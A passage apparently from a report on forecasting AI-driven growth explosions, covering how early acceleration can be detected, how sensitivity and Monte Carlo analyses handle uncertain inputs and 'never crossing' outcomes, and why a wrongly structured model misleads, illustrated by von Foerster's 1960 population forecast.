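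The remaining time stays equally uncertain, relative to its length, as progress continues. If improvements are doublings, the average time to the blow-up is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government that needs 12 months to respond, and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time, would have to start while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months. In this example the expected doubling time is only 4.5 months at the outset, so the government would miss its 95% target even if it started immediately.

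Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. They make the task easy by assuming that the observer sees every improvement, knows the initial pace, and knows exactly how fast progress would accelerate if it did accelerate. The observer decides once, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction.

If each improvement is 1%, the decision comes after 130 improvements, or about 6.6 months, and leaves ten months on average. If each improvement is a doubling, it comes after nine improvements, or about 17 months, and leaves less than two months. If each improvement is tenfold, about eight days remain.

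Real observers would need longer because they don't know the initial pace. This would probably raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%, although Li and colleagues have not proved this figure. It is also unclear what counts as one improvement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. Someone counting these discoveries could defend several different totals.

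### Testing several assumptions together

Modellers commonly test a crossing date in three ways. The simplest is to change one input at a time, as in the table of delays for a sixfold rise. This shows which measurements would be most useful if the rest of the model is right, but it misses interactions between inputs. A modeller who changed depreciation during the boom would find a delay of 17 days, but would not learn that the same change prevents the crossing after a plateau.

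Scenarios change several inputs together to form a coherent story. In one, lenders withdraw, companies stop expanding and they keep old chips longer. A scenario can therefore link a plateau to lower depreciation. But it has no probability attached, and the range between an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario depends on which inputs the modeller chooses to change.

A Monte Carlo analysis draws all the inputs at random from chosen ranges, often thousands of times, and calculates a date for each draw. It can give probabilities and show which input accounts for most of the spread in dates. Its results depend on the ranges and on whether the modeller lets related inputs vary together.

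In *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, the estimate of the compute exponent from all 131 AI models has a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.105, which excludes the estimate of 0.159 from recent large models. A Monte Carlo analysis that drew from this interval could mislead, because it would almost never sample the value that may fit current AI best.

Any of these methods should count never crossing as a possible result. Suppose the boom in the plateau example is equally likely to last 1, 1.5, 2, 3 or 4 years. The stock never reaches 30 in the first two cases, and reaches it after 10.8, 4.1 and 3.7 years in the other three. The average of those three dates is 6.2 years, but it leaves out the two cases that never cross. If "never" is treated as the latest possible date, the median of all five cases is 10.8 years. If more than half of the cases never cross, the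 median is "never", and the probability of crossing by a particular year is more informative.

Even among paths that blow up, the average time to a blow-up may be infinite. That time is inversely proportional to κ, the margin by which research returns exceed the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If κ can be arbitrarily close to zero, a few draws give very late dates. Li and colleagues prove that the average is then infinite, even though every path with a positive κ eventually blows up. In a simulation, the calculated average would tend to keep rising as the modeller added draws.

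With a published 90% interval for r of 0.73 to 2.09, the chance that r is above 1 is 74%. Among those cases, the median blow-up comes after 17 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% take more than ten. Including the 26% of cases that never blow up raises the median to about 27 months.

None of these methods can correct a model with the wrong structure. The 74% comes from a model in which every improvement helps with research immediately. With any fixed delay, the chance is zero, as Ord's argument about generation times implies. Li and colleagues calculate that with a three-month delay and r = 1.39, growth is still extremely fast, and the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every six months. Varying λ and φ in the original model would not reveal the effect of a delay.

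An older forecast had the same weakness. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their curve only allowed the growth rate to rise, so no choice of parameters could have reproduced the slowdown in population growth that began around the end of the 1960s.
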